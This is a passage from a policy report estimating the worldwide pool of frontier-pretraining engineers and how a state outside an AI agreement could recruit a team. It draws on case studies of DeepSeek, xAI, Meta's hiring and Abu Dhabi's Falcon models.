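9,600 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

It would be less with slower chips, and could fall below the threshold. That makes at least five teams, and probably six, not counting any other Chinese company.

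There is less public evidence about runs at 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is well above that level. GPT-4.5 should be above it too, because ten times GPT-4's computation would be about 2 × 10^26. Other developers have very likely passed it without saying so. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the ten largest at any moment, so at most ten developers can have one, and usually fewer do because some developers have several. When Heath asked who was setting the market rate for talent, Rao named seven companies, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Adding a few Chinese developers and removing the weaker American ones gives a reasonable working estimate of eight teams that can do a frontier-scale run.

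Author counts on technical papers usually overstate the number of people who can run frontier pretraining. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, but Cottier puts the core team at 25. The OPT-175B paper has 19, compared with a core team of 11. Papers on current models have much longer author lists, which can include post-training researchers, evaluators, managers and people who contributed one tool. Someone who has moved from Google to OpenAI to Meta may be on all three developers' lists.

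Secrecy leads to undercounting. Companies that publish no papers are left out of the count, and the companies with the most experience of frontier runs now publish the least about them. Author lists also leave out staff of outside firms. The Korean cluster needed engineers from five organisations to find its storage bottleneck, and a count of the model developer's own staff would have missed most of them. Adding up author lists therefore overcounts the open developers and undercounts the closed ones, and there's no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

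### The share a haven would need

The estimates fit together better than they first appear to. Assume eight developers, each with a pretraining team the size of Google's, taking 175 as the middle of Borgeaud's range. That gives a pool of

8 × 175 = 1,400 people

If half of them are researchers working on data and model design, and the other half work on infrastructure and evaluation, there are about 700 researchers, which agrees with Rao's "under 1,000". The five to ten people per developer who could carry out a familiar training run by themselves total 40 to 80 across eight developers, which matches the few dozen at the bottom of Reuters' range. These matches are partly luck, since the inputs are rough, but they show that people who say "a few dozen" and people who say "a thousand" may agree about the facts.

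A state outside the agreement that wanted a frontier-scale run would need a team like Google's, with 175 people. We assume that half of them must already have worked on frontier pretraining, and that the state can fill the other positions by hiring good engineers and training them.

A catch-up run needs fewer. Assume 40 people:

- 12 with frontier experience to plan the run, adapt the software and watch the training, about as many as Meta had for OPT-175B
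- 10 cluster operators, enough to have two on duty at all hours (a week has 168 hours, so each post takes four or five people)
- 10 data engineers
- 8 people for tools and tests

| | Frontier-scale run | Catch-up run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining staff | 175 | 40 |
| Of these, with frontier experience | 88 | 12 |
| Share of a pool of 1,400 | 6% | 0.9% |
| Share if only four developers qualify (pool of 700) | 13% | 1.7% |

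Both columns leave out post-training, which would add many people. They also apply only to a haven that wants its own capability. If a foreign developer brought its staff, the haven might need to hire almost nobody.

The frontier percentage depends on the number of developers and how much of the team has to be experienced, not on the size of Google's team. If Borgeaud's figure were twice as high, the pool and the haven's needs would both double, and the share would stay at 6%. With eight developers, a haven needs half of one team out of eight. If everyone had to be experienced, it would need a whole team, or 12.5% of the pool. The catch-up share depends on team size, but it is small under any reasonable assumption. The table's figure for it is probably too high, because people who have trained models well below the frontier could fill some of the 12 posts.

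Filling 88 posts would take about 6% of the pool of 1,400, but most of those people aren't looking for a job. Fortune (2025) reports that of employees hired over the previous two years, 80% had stayed at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, so between 20% and 36% had left. If pretraining staff move at the same rate, which is a guess, between 280 and 500 of the 1,400 change employers in about two years. To fill the 88 posts, a haven would have to hire between 18% and 31% of the people who moved, competing with companies that don't ask them to emigrate. For the catch-up run, it would have to hire 2% to 4%.

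Recruiters have assembled groups of nearly that size. Mira Murati left as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and had recruited 20 OpenAI employees by the time she announced her own company the following February. A few months later, Reuters' sources put her team at about 60, with no product on the market. A haven would want a group like this, and hers formed in well under a year. But its members knew Murati, and they weren't moving to a country where their work might put them at risk of arrest at home.

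Money alone might not persuade these engineers to move. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been his best financial offer. He joined because it would put people and computing power behind the work he wanted to do. Hiring 20 top staff at $20 million each and another 155 at $540,000 each would cost a state outside the agreement about $480 million a year, which a wealthy government could pay. It would also have to show the first recruits a computing cluster worth moving for and colleagues to work with.

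An agreement could change all of these rates. Fortune's figures come from years when every frontier developer was hiring. If member states stopped frontier training, most of the 1,400 would lose the work they had specialised in, and far more than a third of them might consider an offer to continue it in a haven. Some would go into safer research or retire on their shares. The pool would also stop growing, because nobody in the member states would gain experience of large runs, and existing experts' knowledge would become dated as chips and software changed. A haven would probably have its best chance to recruit in the first year or two.

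## How DeepSeek, xAI and Meta built their teams

DeepSeek, xAI and Meta each had to catch up with the leading developers, and they recruited engineers in different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that began inside a hedge fund, hired mostly in China. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta already employed the people who had trained Llama 3, and in 2025 it began offering outsiders enormous sums to join a new group. A haven state could, in theory, copy any of these approaches.

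### DeepSeek's authors

The long author lists on DeepSeek's papers make its staff easier to study than those of most rivals. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used these lists to trace where the company's people had come from. DeepSeek's first five papers, from January 2024 to February 2025, have 223 authors between them. Zegart and Johnston found institutional histories for 201 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had belonged to an American one at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

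The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University think tank that published the study, released an update in June 2026 covering two more papers and 356 authors. The share who had never left Chinese institutions was almost unchanged at 53.5% (145 of 271). The number with an American affiliation rose to 80, or about 30%.

DeepSeek's core team had more international experience than the rest of its researchers. Thirty-one people appear on all five of the original papers, and half of the 28 whose histories are available had spent part of their careers abroad. In the update, only 10 of the 31 people on every paper had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

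These figures may be inaccurate. OpenAlex infers where people worked from what they published, and it can merge researchers who share a name. Its records placed 15 of DeepSeek's authors in American posts in 2025, including at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. The study also lists Bingxuan Wang among those who went to the United States and stayed, although he worked on all five papers and later joined Tencent, another Chinese company. Errors like these make the staff look more foreign than they are. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing would appear never to have left China. The data probably can't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

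Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains, since most of those in the study went back. But the sample consists of people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, so a Chinese graduate who stayed in California and joined Google is very unlikely to be in it. The study shows that DeepSeek was able to find people with American training, but not how many emigrants would come home if asked. The update's finding that 70% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China is therefore weak evidence that a haven could bring back its own emigrants.

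### What a small state would lack

The 211 authors with OpenAlex profiles had links to 368 Chinese institutions. Fifty-three authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, or to its 153 affiliated institutes. Twenty-one had links to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua.

A country of 10 million people has about 1/140 of China's population. If it produced this kind of researcher at China's rate, it would have roughly one person for the 145 home-trained authors at DeepSeek. If China has ten companies with as many such people as DeepSeek, the small country would have about ten people in total. A country of that size with excellent universities might produce five times as many, or 50, before subtracting any who took jobs abroad. Fifty people could fill most of a catch-up team with capable graduates, but none of them would have worked on a large run.

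A large state outside the agreement might not need to attract engineers. If China refused to sign, DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals could carry on with the people they already employ.

### Learning on bigger runs

DeepSeek's staff seem to have gained much of their experience by training one model after another. The standard formula gives a rough size for each run, counting only the parameters that a model uses on each token:

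| Model | Date | Parameters used per token | Training text (tokens) | Estimated FLOP | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | 156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 197 |

The compute used in DeepSeek's training runs grew about fourfold in eleven months. V3 still used about a sixth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, so it was a catch-up run. DeepSeek reports that the run was remarkably smooth and that the team never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

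The V3 paper lists 148 authors in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data, 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. The earlier estimate of 40 pretraining staff for a catch-up run looks low in comparison and is better treated as a minimum, even though some of the 148 worked on post-training and others devised new methods that a haven could now copy from the paper.

### How DeepSeek kept its people

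Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that 25 of the 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek papers (6.4%) have left the company. Fortune reported far higher losses at four Western developers, 20% to 36% over two years, but it counted recent hires rather than paper authors.

The losses were heavier among top researchers. *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody at DeepSeek starts a company"; 冯, 2026) lists four researchers who took other jobs between November 2025 and April 2026. All four, including Wang, belonged to the group of 31 that Zegart and Johnston identified, so that group lost at least 13% of its members in about six months. They stayed in China, moving to Xiaomi, Tencent, ByteDance and a self-driving company. A haven with only one developer would probably lose such people to another country.

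Money played a part in at least one departure from DeepSeek. ByteDance reportedly gave Guo Daya, who had helped create DeepSeek's R1 model, a package worth nearly 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. DeepSeek is unlikely to outbid a company of that size, but it releases its models openly, which gives researchers public credit for their work. 冯 also describes its working conditions as unusually relaxed. Nobody clocks in or works overtime, there is no formal performance review, and researchers mostly report straight to the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang reasons that tired people make bad decisions, which waste scarce computing power.

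Since 2026 DeepSeek has also had shares worth owning. It raised more than $7 billion in its first round of outside funding, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By November, 冯 put the valuation at more than 500 billion yuan. The company had a few hundred employees, and 冯 had heard of few departures since the first round. If 300 employees together held options on 5% of the company (both numbers are guesses), the average holding would be worth about 83 million yuan. ByteDance was reportedly paying Guo slightly more than that each year, but most of those 300 will never get such an offer.

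Liang told investors in May 2026 that team stability mattered more than money or resources, and that instability was DeepSeek's biggest risk. He also required them, as a condition of investing, not to poach his staff or fund his competitors. A haven's government could impose similar rules on every employer in the country, but they would do little to stop a recruiter in California.

At the same meeting, Liang called computing power the biggest constraint and said it mattered more than know-how in the gap with the United States, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The two remarks are compatible, because more chips would let DeepSeek train larger models today, but it could not use the chips it has if it lost its team. Liang reportedly said the chip shortage also makes it harder to keep the best specialists. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74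 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) reports this remark but warns that nobody has independently confirmed the full leaked transcript.

### xAI's founders

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. Some of them had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to DIGIT's *Elon Musk Launches New Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI*. The previous employers of six appear in The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), and other reports fill in most of the dates and reasons for leaving:

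| Founder | Came from | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Mid-2024, back to OpenAI |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | August 2025, to start an AI safety fund |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | By February 2026 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026, because of illness |
| Tony Wu | Google, Stanford | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |

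The other five had left by the end of March 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026).

xAI was quick. It released Grok 4, still the largest training run with a public estimate, in July 2025, two years after the announcement. An earlier Grok model may have reached frontier scale before that, so two years is an upper limit if the clock starts in July 2023. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) dates the company's launch to March 2023, which would add four months.

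xAI also started small. Ten months after the announcement, DW's *AI Lexicon* (2024) put the technical team at 35 people, including Musk. That is a fifth the size of Google's pretraining team, and it had to do all the other technical work as well. The company grew later. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that about 60 people in the image and video group alone lost their jobs in late 2026.

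At least nine of xAI's eleven founders left after Grok 4 came out. The founding group mostly stayed together until xAI reached the frontier, then broke up within nine months. This is encouraging for a haven that wants one very large model, but a haven that wants to stay at the frontier would need people willing to remain much longer.

Musk has since said that xAI was not built properly the first time and needed rebuilding from its foundations. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, that xAI had fallen behind. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February and had just paid $60 billion for Cursor to catch up, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). The account of the meeting comes from five anonymous insiders who spoke to The Information.

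The order of events doesn't show whether xAI fell behind because its founders left. People may have left because the company was already falling behind, or because of how Musk reorganized it. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) puts most weight on the restructuring that followed the merger with SpaceX, which changed who reported to whom and ended much of xAI's independence. The Financial Times reported a new round of layoffs in the same month that the last founders left, so some departures across the company were Musk's decision.

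### Meta's offers

In 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence group to attract researchers who could work out what to do next. It already had enough people who could keep a cluster running.

The most famous figure for Meta's offers comes from a competitor, Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said in June 2025 that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI, some with signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay. Altman had an incentive to make anyone who accepted look greedy. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, also mentions a reported offer of more than $1 billion to one person, without saying who made it.

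The sum for Meta's best-known hire is better established. Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new group. Meta also got a share of the company, so the full sum can't be counted as the cost of hiring Wang.

Several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Axios gives no total, so "several" may be a small part of the group. Meta already had the lowest retention of the four developers that Fortune compared. Paying recruits more than they could get elsewhere was not enough to stop some from leaving quickly.

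Altman described Meta's approach as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. He thought many more people were capable of it, certainly thousands and perhaps hundreds of thousands. That is far above any other estimate of the worldwide pool, but he was talking about ability, and the other estimates mostly count people with experience. If he is right, a haven could find talented people almost anywhere, but it would have to wait while they learned.

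### Why people moved and why they left

The form of pay matters as well as the amount. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. A haven's government could match the salaries but would have trouble matching the shares. If a company traded with few other countries and no major exchange would list it, its stock would be worth whatever the government promised to pay for it.

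Some researchers also worry that AI systems will soon do their jobs and leave them with no bargaining power, which could make it easier for a haven to recruit them. Someone who expects to earn $5 million a year for only three more years might well accept $30 million up front to spend those years abroad.

A haven with a large data centre could offer researchers access to chips more easily than any other attraction. Top researchers told Axios that they care a lot about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. At present they often have to choose between these. Likomanova argues in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that researchers leave large developers for new research companies to explore ideas without pressure to ship products, while the large developers still offer the best pay and the most chips. She recruits for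 a venture capital firm that backs such companies, so she has a stake in the trend. A haven with no customers to serve could offer both the freedom and the chips, and nobody could match that offer if an agreement had stopped frontier work everywhere else.

Wu said on leaving xAI that a small team with AI tools could now "move mountains". If many researchers come to believe this, fewer will see a reason to join any large organization, including one run by a government.

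Colleagues can influence people to leave a company as well as to join one. Former colleagues followed Murati from OpenAI to her company, Thinking Machines Lab, but four of its co-founders then left in a single year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said the role was damaging her health, and The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI.

People who have worked at xAI also describe exhaustion and health problems. Yang believes that overwork there brought on the symptoms of an old case of Lyme disease. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on xAI's audio models, told NBC News that he regularly worked twelve-hour days, including on weekends and holidays. He also found the work boring, because every AI company was building the same thing. DeepSeek's short hours look sensible by comparison, but the two companies differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much the hours mattered.

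How much mission matters is harder to judge, because people rarely admit to moving for money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about new staff joining for the money, according to one of Axios's sources. At DeepSeek, Liang tells investors that China needs someone at the frontier of the technology. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats his conviction as sincere because he has put so much of his own fortune into the company. A similar national appeal might persuade a haven's own citizens, but probably not foreigners, unless they objected to the agreement and saw the haven as the last place to continue work they believed in.

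### Whether a rich state could do the same

Lack of money would not stop a haven from hiring a team. By an earlier estimate, a frontier-scale run needs 88 people who have already worked on one. Giving each of them the $100 million bonus that Altman described would cost $8.8 billion. At the same rate, the 12 experienced people in a catch-up team would cost $1.2 billion. A government with a large oil fund could pay either sum, and SpaceX paid nearly seven times the larger one for Cursor.

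But a haven would be asking engineers to move to another country, which most of the people xAI and Meta recruited didn't have to do. When Musk announced xAI, the company used its website to invite engineers to join it in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Digital Trends noted. Many candidates already lived there or elsewhere in the United States. A few probably did move from abroad, since Ba taught in Toronto and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. They were moving to the largest concentration of AI employers in the world, where a disappointed recruit could find another job without moving house. Kosic went back to OpenAI after about a year.

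A haven might have only one employer for AI engineers. That would help keep people once they arrived, because quitting would mean emigrating again, but it would also discourage them from coming, especially if their home state might arrest them when they returned. Their partners would need jobs and their children would need schools. A recruiter can arrange these fairly easily for a dozen families, but for several hundred people the task starts to resemble building a town.

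A haven also could not use all the methods that American companies use. Meta recruited Wang by investing in his company, and SpaceX got Cursor's engineers by buying the company. Under an agreement, a member state could block a foreign government from buying an AI company on its territory. The haven would have to recruit people one at a time, or persuade a group to resign together as Murati did.

The haven would have to recruit more people to make up for departures. If it kept only 64% of its recruits over two years, as Meta did, it would have to hire 88 / 0.64 ≈ 138 experienced people to have 88 left. That is about 10% of the estimated worldwide pool of 1,400, instead of 6%. At DeepSeek's rate of loss, it would need to hire only 94. But most of DeepSeek's staff were living in their own country, where many had studied, and China's limits on foreign travel may have kept some from leaving.

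A haven would do better to combine the approaches than to copy one. It could pay a dozen experienced people to come for two years, about as long as most of xAI's founders stayed, and have them teach local graduates through a series of increasingly large training runs like DeepSeek's. This might produce a catch-up model even if every foreigner then went home. But it requires a supply of good graduates, and a small state would have to start educating them years before the agreement began.

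## How Abu Dhabi built and rebuilt the Falcon team

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, has already tried something close to this plan. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a language model trained with about a fifth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The three people who ran the pretraining came from LightOn, a small company in Paris, and by early 2024 they had started their own company. TII then built a new team, whose models have far fewer parameters than Falcon 180B.

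### The Arabic model

LightOn began in 2016 as a developer of optical processors and switched to language models in 2020. According to its *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the filing for its stock market listing, LightOn trained a French model with 1.5 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 10 billion in early 2022. It also helped to design and train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that more than 1,000 researchers built. LightOn had therefore already worked on a model nearly as large as Falcon 180B.

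In December 2021 the two organisations signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually commits neither side to much. TII (2021) announced that it would use LightOn's know-how to build its own expertise, starting with an Arabic language model. That model, the 10-billion-parameter NOOR, came out less than four months later. TII trained it on 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. If those chips had run at 40% of their maximum speed for all 111 days between the two announcements, they would have done about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of what Falcon 180B needed.

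NOOR was also meant to teach TII's staff. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) quotes Abdulaziz Alshamsi, an Emirati researcher and PhD student, as saying that he had learned advanced technical skills. He also mentions training workshops. Falcon shows how much the staff had learned a year later.

### Who ran Falcon's pretraining

TII released three Falcon models in 2023, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), work on the software began in August 2022 and training began in December. The team finished training in the first half of 2023. The paper lists 14 authors, all affiliated with TII, and an appendix describes what each did. It credits three people, Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, with pretraining and with checking the hardware for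 errors. Pannier and Hesslow also wrote the training software, and Launay shared the leadership with TII's Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on Falcon's training text, identifies employers more precisely. It lists four of its nine authors at TII and five at LightOn, including Pannier, Launay and Hesslow. The paper dates from June 2023, when the training was finished or nearly finished.

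TII's own staff did much of the other work, including preparing data, looking after infrastructure, testing the models and running some of the experiments on model design. Alshamsi worked on text from books. But everyone the appendix lists under pretraining, training software or hardware checks was one of the five people from LightOn. After a year and a half of collaboration, TII's staff had learned the jobs that people can practise on small models, but apparently not how to carry out the run itself.

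TII's *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the 40-billion-parameter model as an advance in the country's "sovereign capabilities" and doesn't mention LightOn. TII's *Falcon 40B* calls the same model "home-grown". TII owned the model and presumably paid for it, but anyone judging Abu Dhabi as a haven from TII's publicity would have credited it with a pretraining team that belonged to LightOn.

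### The contract and the place of work

The terms under which LightOn's staff worked on Falcon don't seem to be public. Customers of LightOn's Forge service train their own models on a supercomputer or rented chips, using software and support from LightOn. The support includes "babysitting", the filing's term for having people watch the model while it trains. LightOn (2024) lists an unnamed "research institute in EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) as an early Forge customer. TII fits that description, but so would other institutes.

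According to its accounts, LightOn's revenue was about €8 million in 2023, four times the 2022 figure, and the company attributes much of the rise to Forge. If TII had been its only customer in both years, it would have paid LightOn at most around €10 million, about half of what Google DeepMind reportedly offered individual top researchers for a single year. TII may also have paid some of the specialists directly, which would raise the total.

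Launay's biography makes a direct contract plausible. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay* lists him at LightOn from 2019 to 2023, at TII from 2022 to 2023, and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in 2023. He may have held the LightOn and TII jobs at the same time, or he may have been a LightOn employee assigned to TII's project. The second explanation seems likelier because the June 2023 paper still lists him under LightOn and not under TII. Pannier's biography also supports it. According to RAISE Summit's *Baptiste Pannier*, he joined LightOn in 2021 to help it train larger models, then worked on "the Falcon LLM project". The biography doesn't mention a job at TII.

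If Pannier's own dates are right, he, Launay and Hesslow were already colleagues in Paris before they worked at TII in Abu Dhabi. TII would therefore have hired an existing team, which is quicker than forming one. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, gives the impression that Launay and Hesslow first worked with Pannier at TII.

It is less clear whether the three moved to Abu Dhabi. They probably did much of the work from Paris, but this is a guess based on addresses. LightOn's office was in Paris, Launay was also attached to a laboratory at the École normale supérieure there, and the three later based their own company there. The chips belonged to Amazon, and engineers can operate a rented cluster from anywhere with a good connection.

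### The run on 4,096 rented chips

Falcon 180B read 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so their figure comes to the same total, which is 18% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

It is also slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024, though DeepSeek's paper lists 14 times as many authors as Falcon's. That comparison makes the Falcon team look more efficient than it was, because its designers kept to proven methods and concentrated on pretraining. Still, the earlier estimate of 40 people for a catch-up run, 12 of them with frontier experience, looks high for a run of this kind, since TII needed only 14 authors, three of whom ran the pretraining, plus help from Amazon.

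The three had to scale up from the 384 chips that trained Falcon 40B to the 4,096 that Falcon 180B eventually used. Amazon's cluster was cheap partly because each chip had a quarter of the network capacity available in the best clusters of the time. A simple public method for dividing the model among the chips worked poorly on that cluster, so Pannier and Hesslow wrote their own software, Gigatron, which TII did not release.

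Gigatron divided the work in three ways. It split each layer of the model among 8 chips and divided the stack of layers into 8 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 64 chips. It then ran 64 copies on different text:

8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 chips

Memory was tight. Training with their method takes 20 bytes per parameter, which is 3,600 gigabytes for each copy, or 56 for each of its 64 chips. The A100s they rented held only 40. But 16 of the 20 bytes are records that every copy would otherwise store in full. Gigatron shared those records among the 64 copies, which reduced the requirement to

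4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes per parameter

or 765 gigabytes per copy. That is 12 gigabytes per chip and leaves room for the calculations. The technique was already public, but the team had to make it work together with everything else on an unfamiliar cluster.

Machines that exchange a lot of data should be close together, but Amazon doesn't tell customers which of their machines are. The Falcon team therefore measured the connections itself. With 512 machines there are 130,816 pairs, too many to test one at a time, so the software tested 256 pairs at once and could cover them all in 511 rounds. It then assigned work to the machines based on the measured speeds.

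Renting also made faults harder to trace. Whenever the run restarted, Amazon supplied a new, anonymous set of machines, so the team could not keep a list of suspect ones. Most hardware failures came from chips with corrupted memory, which often gave no error code and produced NaN ("not a number") values. The engineers ran a series of large multiplications on every machine before each start, and checked the traffic between machines for NaNs during training. After each of the nine loss spikes they counted, they went back to a checkpoint from before the spike and skipped a billion tokens. Nine skips would leave out 0.26% of the training text.

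If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the run used about 8.4 million chip-hours, equivalent to 85 days on the full cluster. It must have taken longer than that, because the cluster grew during training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing time would have cost about $17 million, more than LightOn could have charged.

Almazrouei and colleagues claim that the resulting model was one of the three best language models in the world, behind GPT-4 and level with Google's PaLM 2. They ran most of the tests themselves, and several rivals had published few results for comparison. Even so, a government with no previous large model had trained one using a fifth of GPT-4's computation about six months after GPT-4 came out.

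The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained Falcon with specialists from France and chips from Amazon, an American company. In its paper, the team thanked Amazon's staff for supporting the project throughout and enabling it to reach 4,096 chips. If France and the United States had both joined an agreement that banned such help, TII would still have had its data and some of its own infrastructure staff, but not the people who ran the training or the cluster they used.

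### The three leave

TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, according to noze's *Falcon*. Before the end of that year, Launay was at Hugging Face, where he led a team on very large models. Pannier and Hesslow also worked there. In March 2024 the three announced their own company, Adaptive ML, which had nine employees, $20 million from investors and a reported valuation of $100 million.

Kahn doesn't report why they left. As founders they owned part of a company that might grow, which a contract to train a government's model would not have given them. The three had run a large pretraining job, but they also moved to a different kind of work, because Adaptive's product adjusts existing models to a customer's needs. Estimates of the worldwide pool that count everyone with pretraining experience will include people like them, whom a haven would have to persuade to return to pretraining.

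TII had few ways to stop the three from leaving. A state can offer its own employees housing, long contracts or a stake in the project, but these three worked for LightOn and could resign without leaving Paris.

### The second team

By September 2024, TII had made Hakim Hacid chief researcher of the centre that produces Falcon, a title Debbah held in March 2023. Hacid had joined TII in 2022 from Zayed University, also in the Emirates, after six years at Bell Labs, according to TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints Dr. Hakim Hacid Chief Researcher* (2024). He earned his doctorate in Lyon. His appointment was partly an internal promotion, although he is not among the Falcon paper's 14 authors.

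Jingwei Zuo leads the team that makes the Falcon models. He studied at Huazhong University in China, then at the Sorbonne, and completed his doctorate at Paris-Saclay in 2022, according to NVIDIA's *Jingwei Zuo*. He cannot have had many years of experience with large training runs when he took over. TII seems to have accepted somebody who could learn the job instead of looking for another group that had already done it.

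The change of staff was extensive. *AllMem* (2026) lists the first ten names on the 2025 paper about Falcon-H1, one of the new team's main models. They include Zuo and Hacid but none of the 2023 paper's 14 authors, though some of those 14 could appear further down the list.

Before Falcon-H1, the new team had produced Falcon 3 and Falcon-Mamba. The figures for Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 below are reported sizes for the largest models, and less certain than those for 2023:

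| Model | Released | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 3 | 2024 | 10 billion | 14 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-H1 | 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |

TII's models shrank after 2023 and have only partly regained their earlier size, but within two years TII was again using about as much computation to train them. Falcon 180B was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, and the largest Falcon-H1 on more than 500. Training a smaller model for longer produces a model that is cheaper to use, because the cost of each answer depends mainly on the number of parameters.

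Falcon-H1 also has a more experimental design. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each new token with all the earlier ones and so becomes slow on long texts. Falcon-H1 adds a second mechanism, called Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text. The two work side by side in every layer, according to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), which tests versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The first Falcon team had considered similar designs but avoided them because nobody had proved them at scale.

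TII continued in this direction in 2026. In January it announced Falcon-H1 Arabic and claimed higher accuracy from smaller models, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). Falcon-H1R, released the same year, is a reasoning version meant to improve its answers by computing for longer on each question.

### Lost ability or a change of plan

One explanation for the small models is that TII could no longer train large ones. The timing fits, since everyone credited with running the pretraining left and TII's next models were a fraction of the size. The new leaders came from university research, where few people get to operate thousands of chips.

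The other explanation is that TII no longer wanted a model like Falcon 180B. Almazrouei and colleagues suggest a server with eight large A100s to run it, while the 7-billion-parameter version runs on an ordinary laptop. A research centre that gives its models away and wants people to adopt them has good reason to prefer the small one. Money was probably not the obstacle. GCC AI Research's *TII, LightOn Partner to Build NOOR Platform for Exascale Computing* mentions that TII committed $300 million for open AI projects, which at the price assumed above would rent the chips for about 17 runs of Falcon 180B's size.

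If the reported figures for Falcon-H1 are right, TII probably did not lose the ability to train large models altogether. A team that has completed a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP can train models with about as much computation as the LightOn group used. Even if the largest model was trained on only half as much text as reported, it used nearly half of Falcon 180B's computation.

But the later run may have been much easier. An H100 does roughly three times as much useful work as an A100. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 1,024 H100s could have trained the largest Falcon-H1 in about 104 days. A cluster a quarter the size of the one LightOn's people ran would also break down less often, and by 2025 much more recovery software was free. So we can't tell from the total computation whether the new team could keep 4,096 chips working on one job.

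TII has also fallen far behind the frontier in training computation. Falcon 180B used 18% of GPT-4's estimated computation, while the reported figure for Falcon-H1 is under 1% of Grok 4's. Either explanation would account for this decline, as would a shortage of chips.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know the size of the cluster used to train each model since 2023 and its effective training time. If the new team has kept several thousand chips busy for months with little waste, it has the skill and has chosen to train small models. If TII started large runs and abandoned them, or had a big cluster available but used it only for many small jobs, that would suggest the team lacks the skill.

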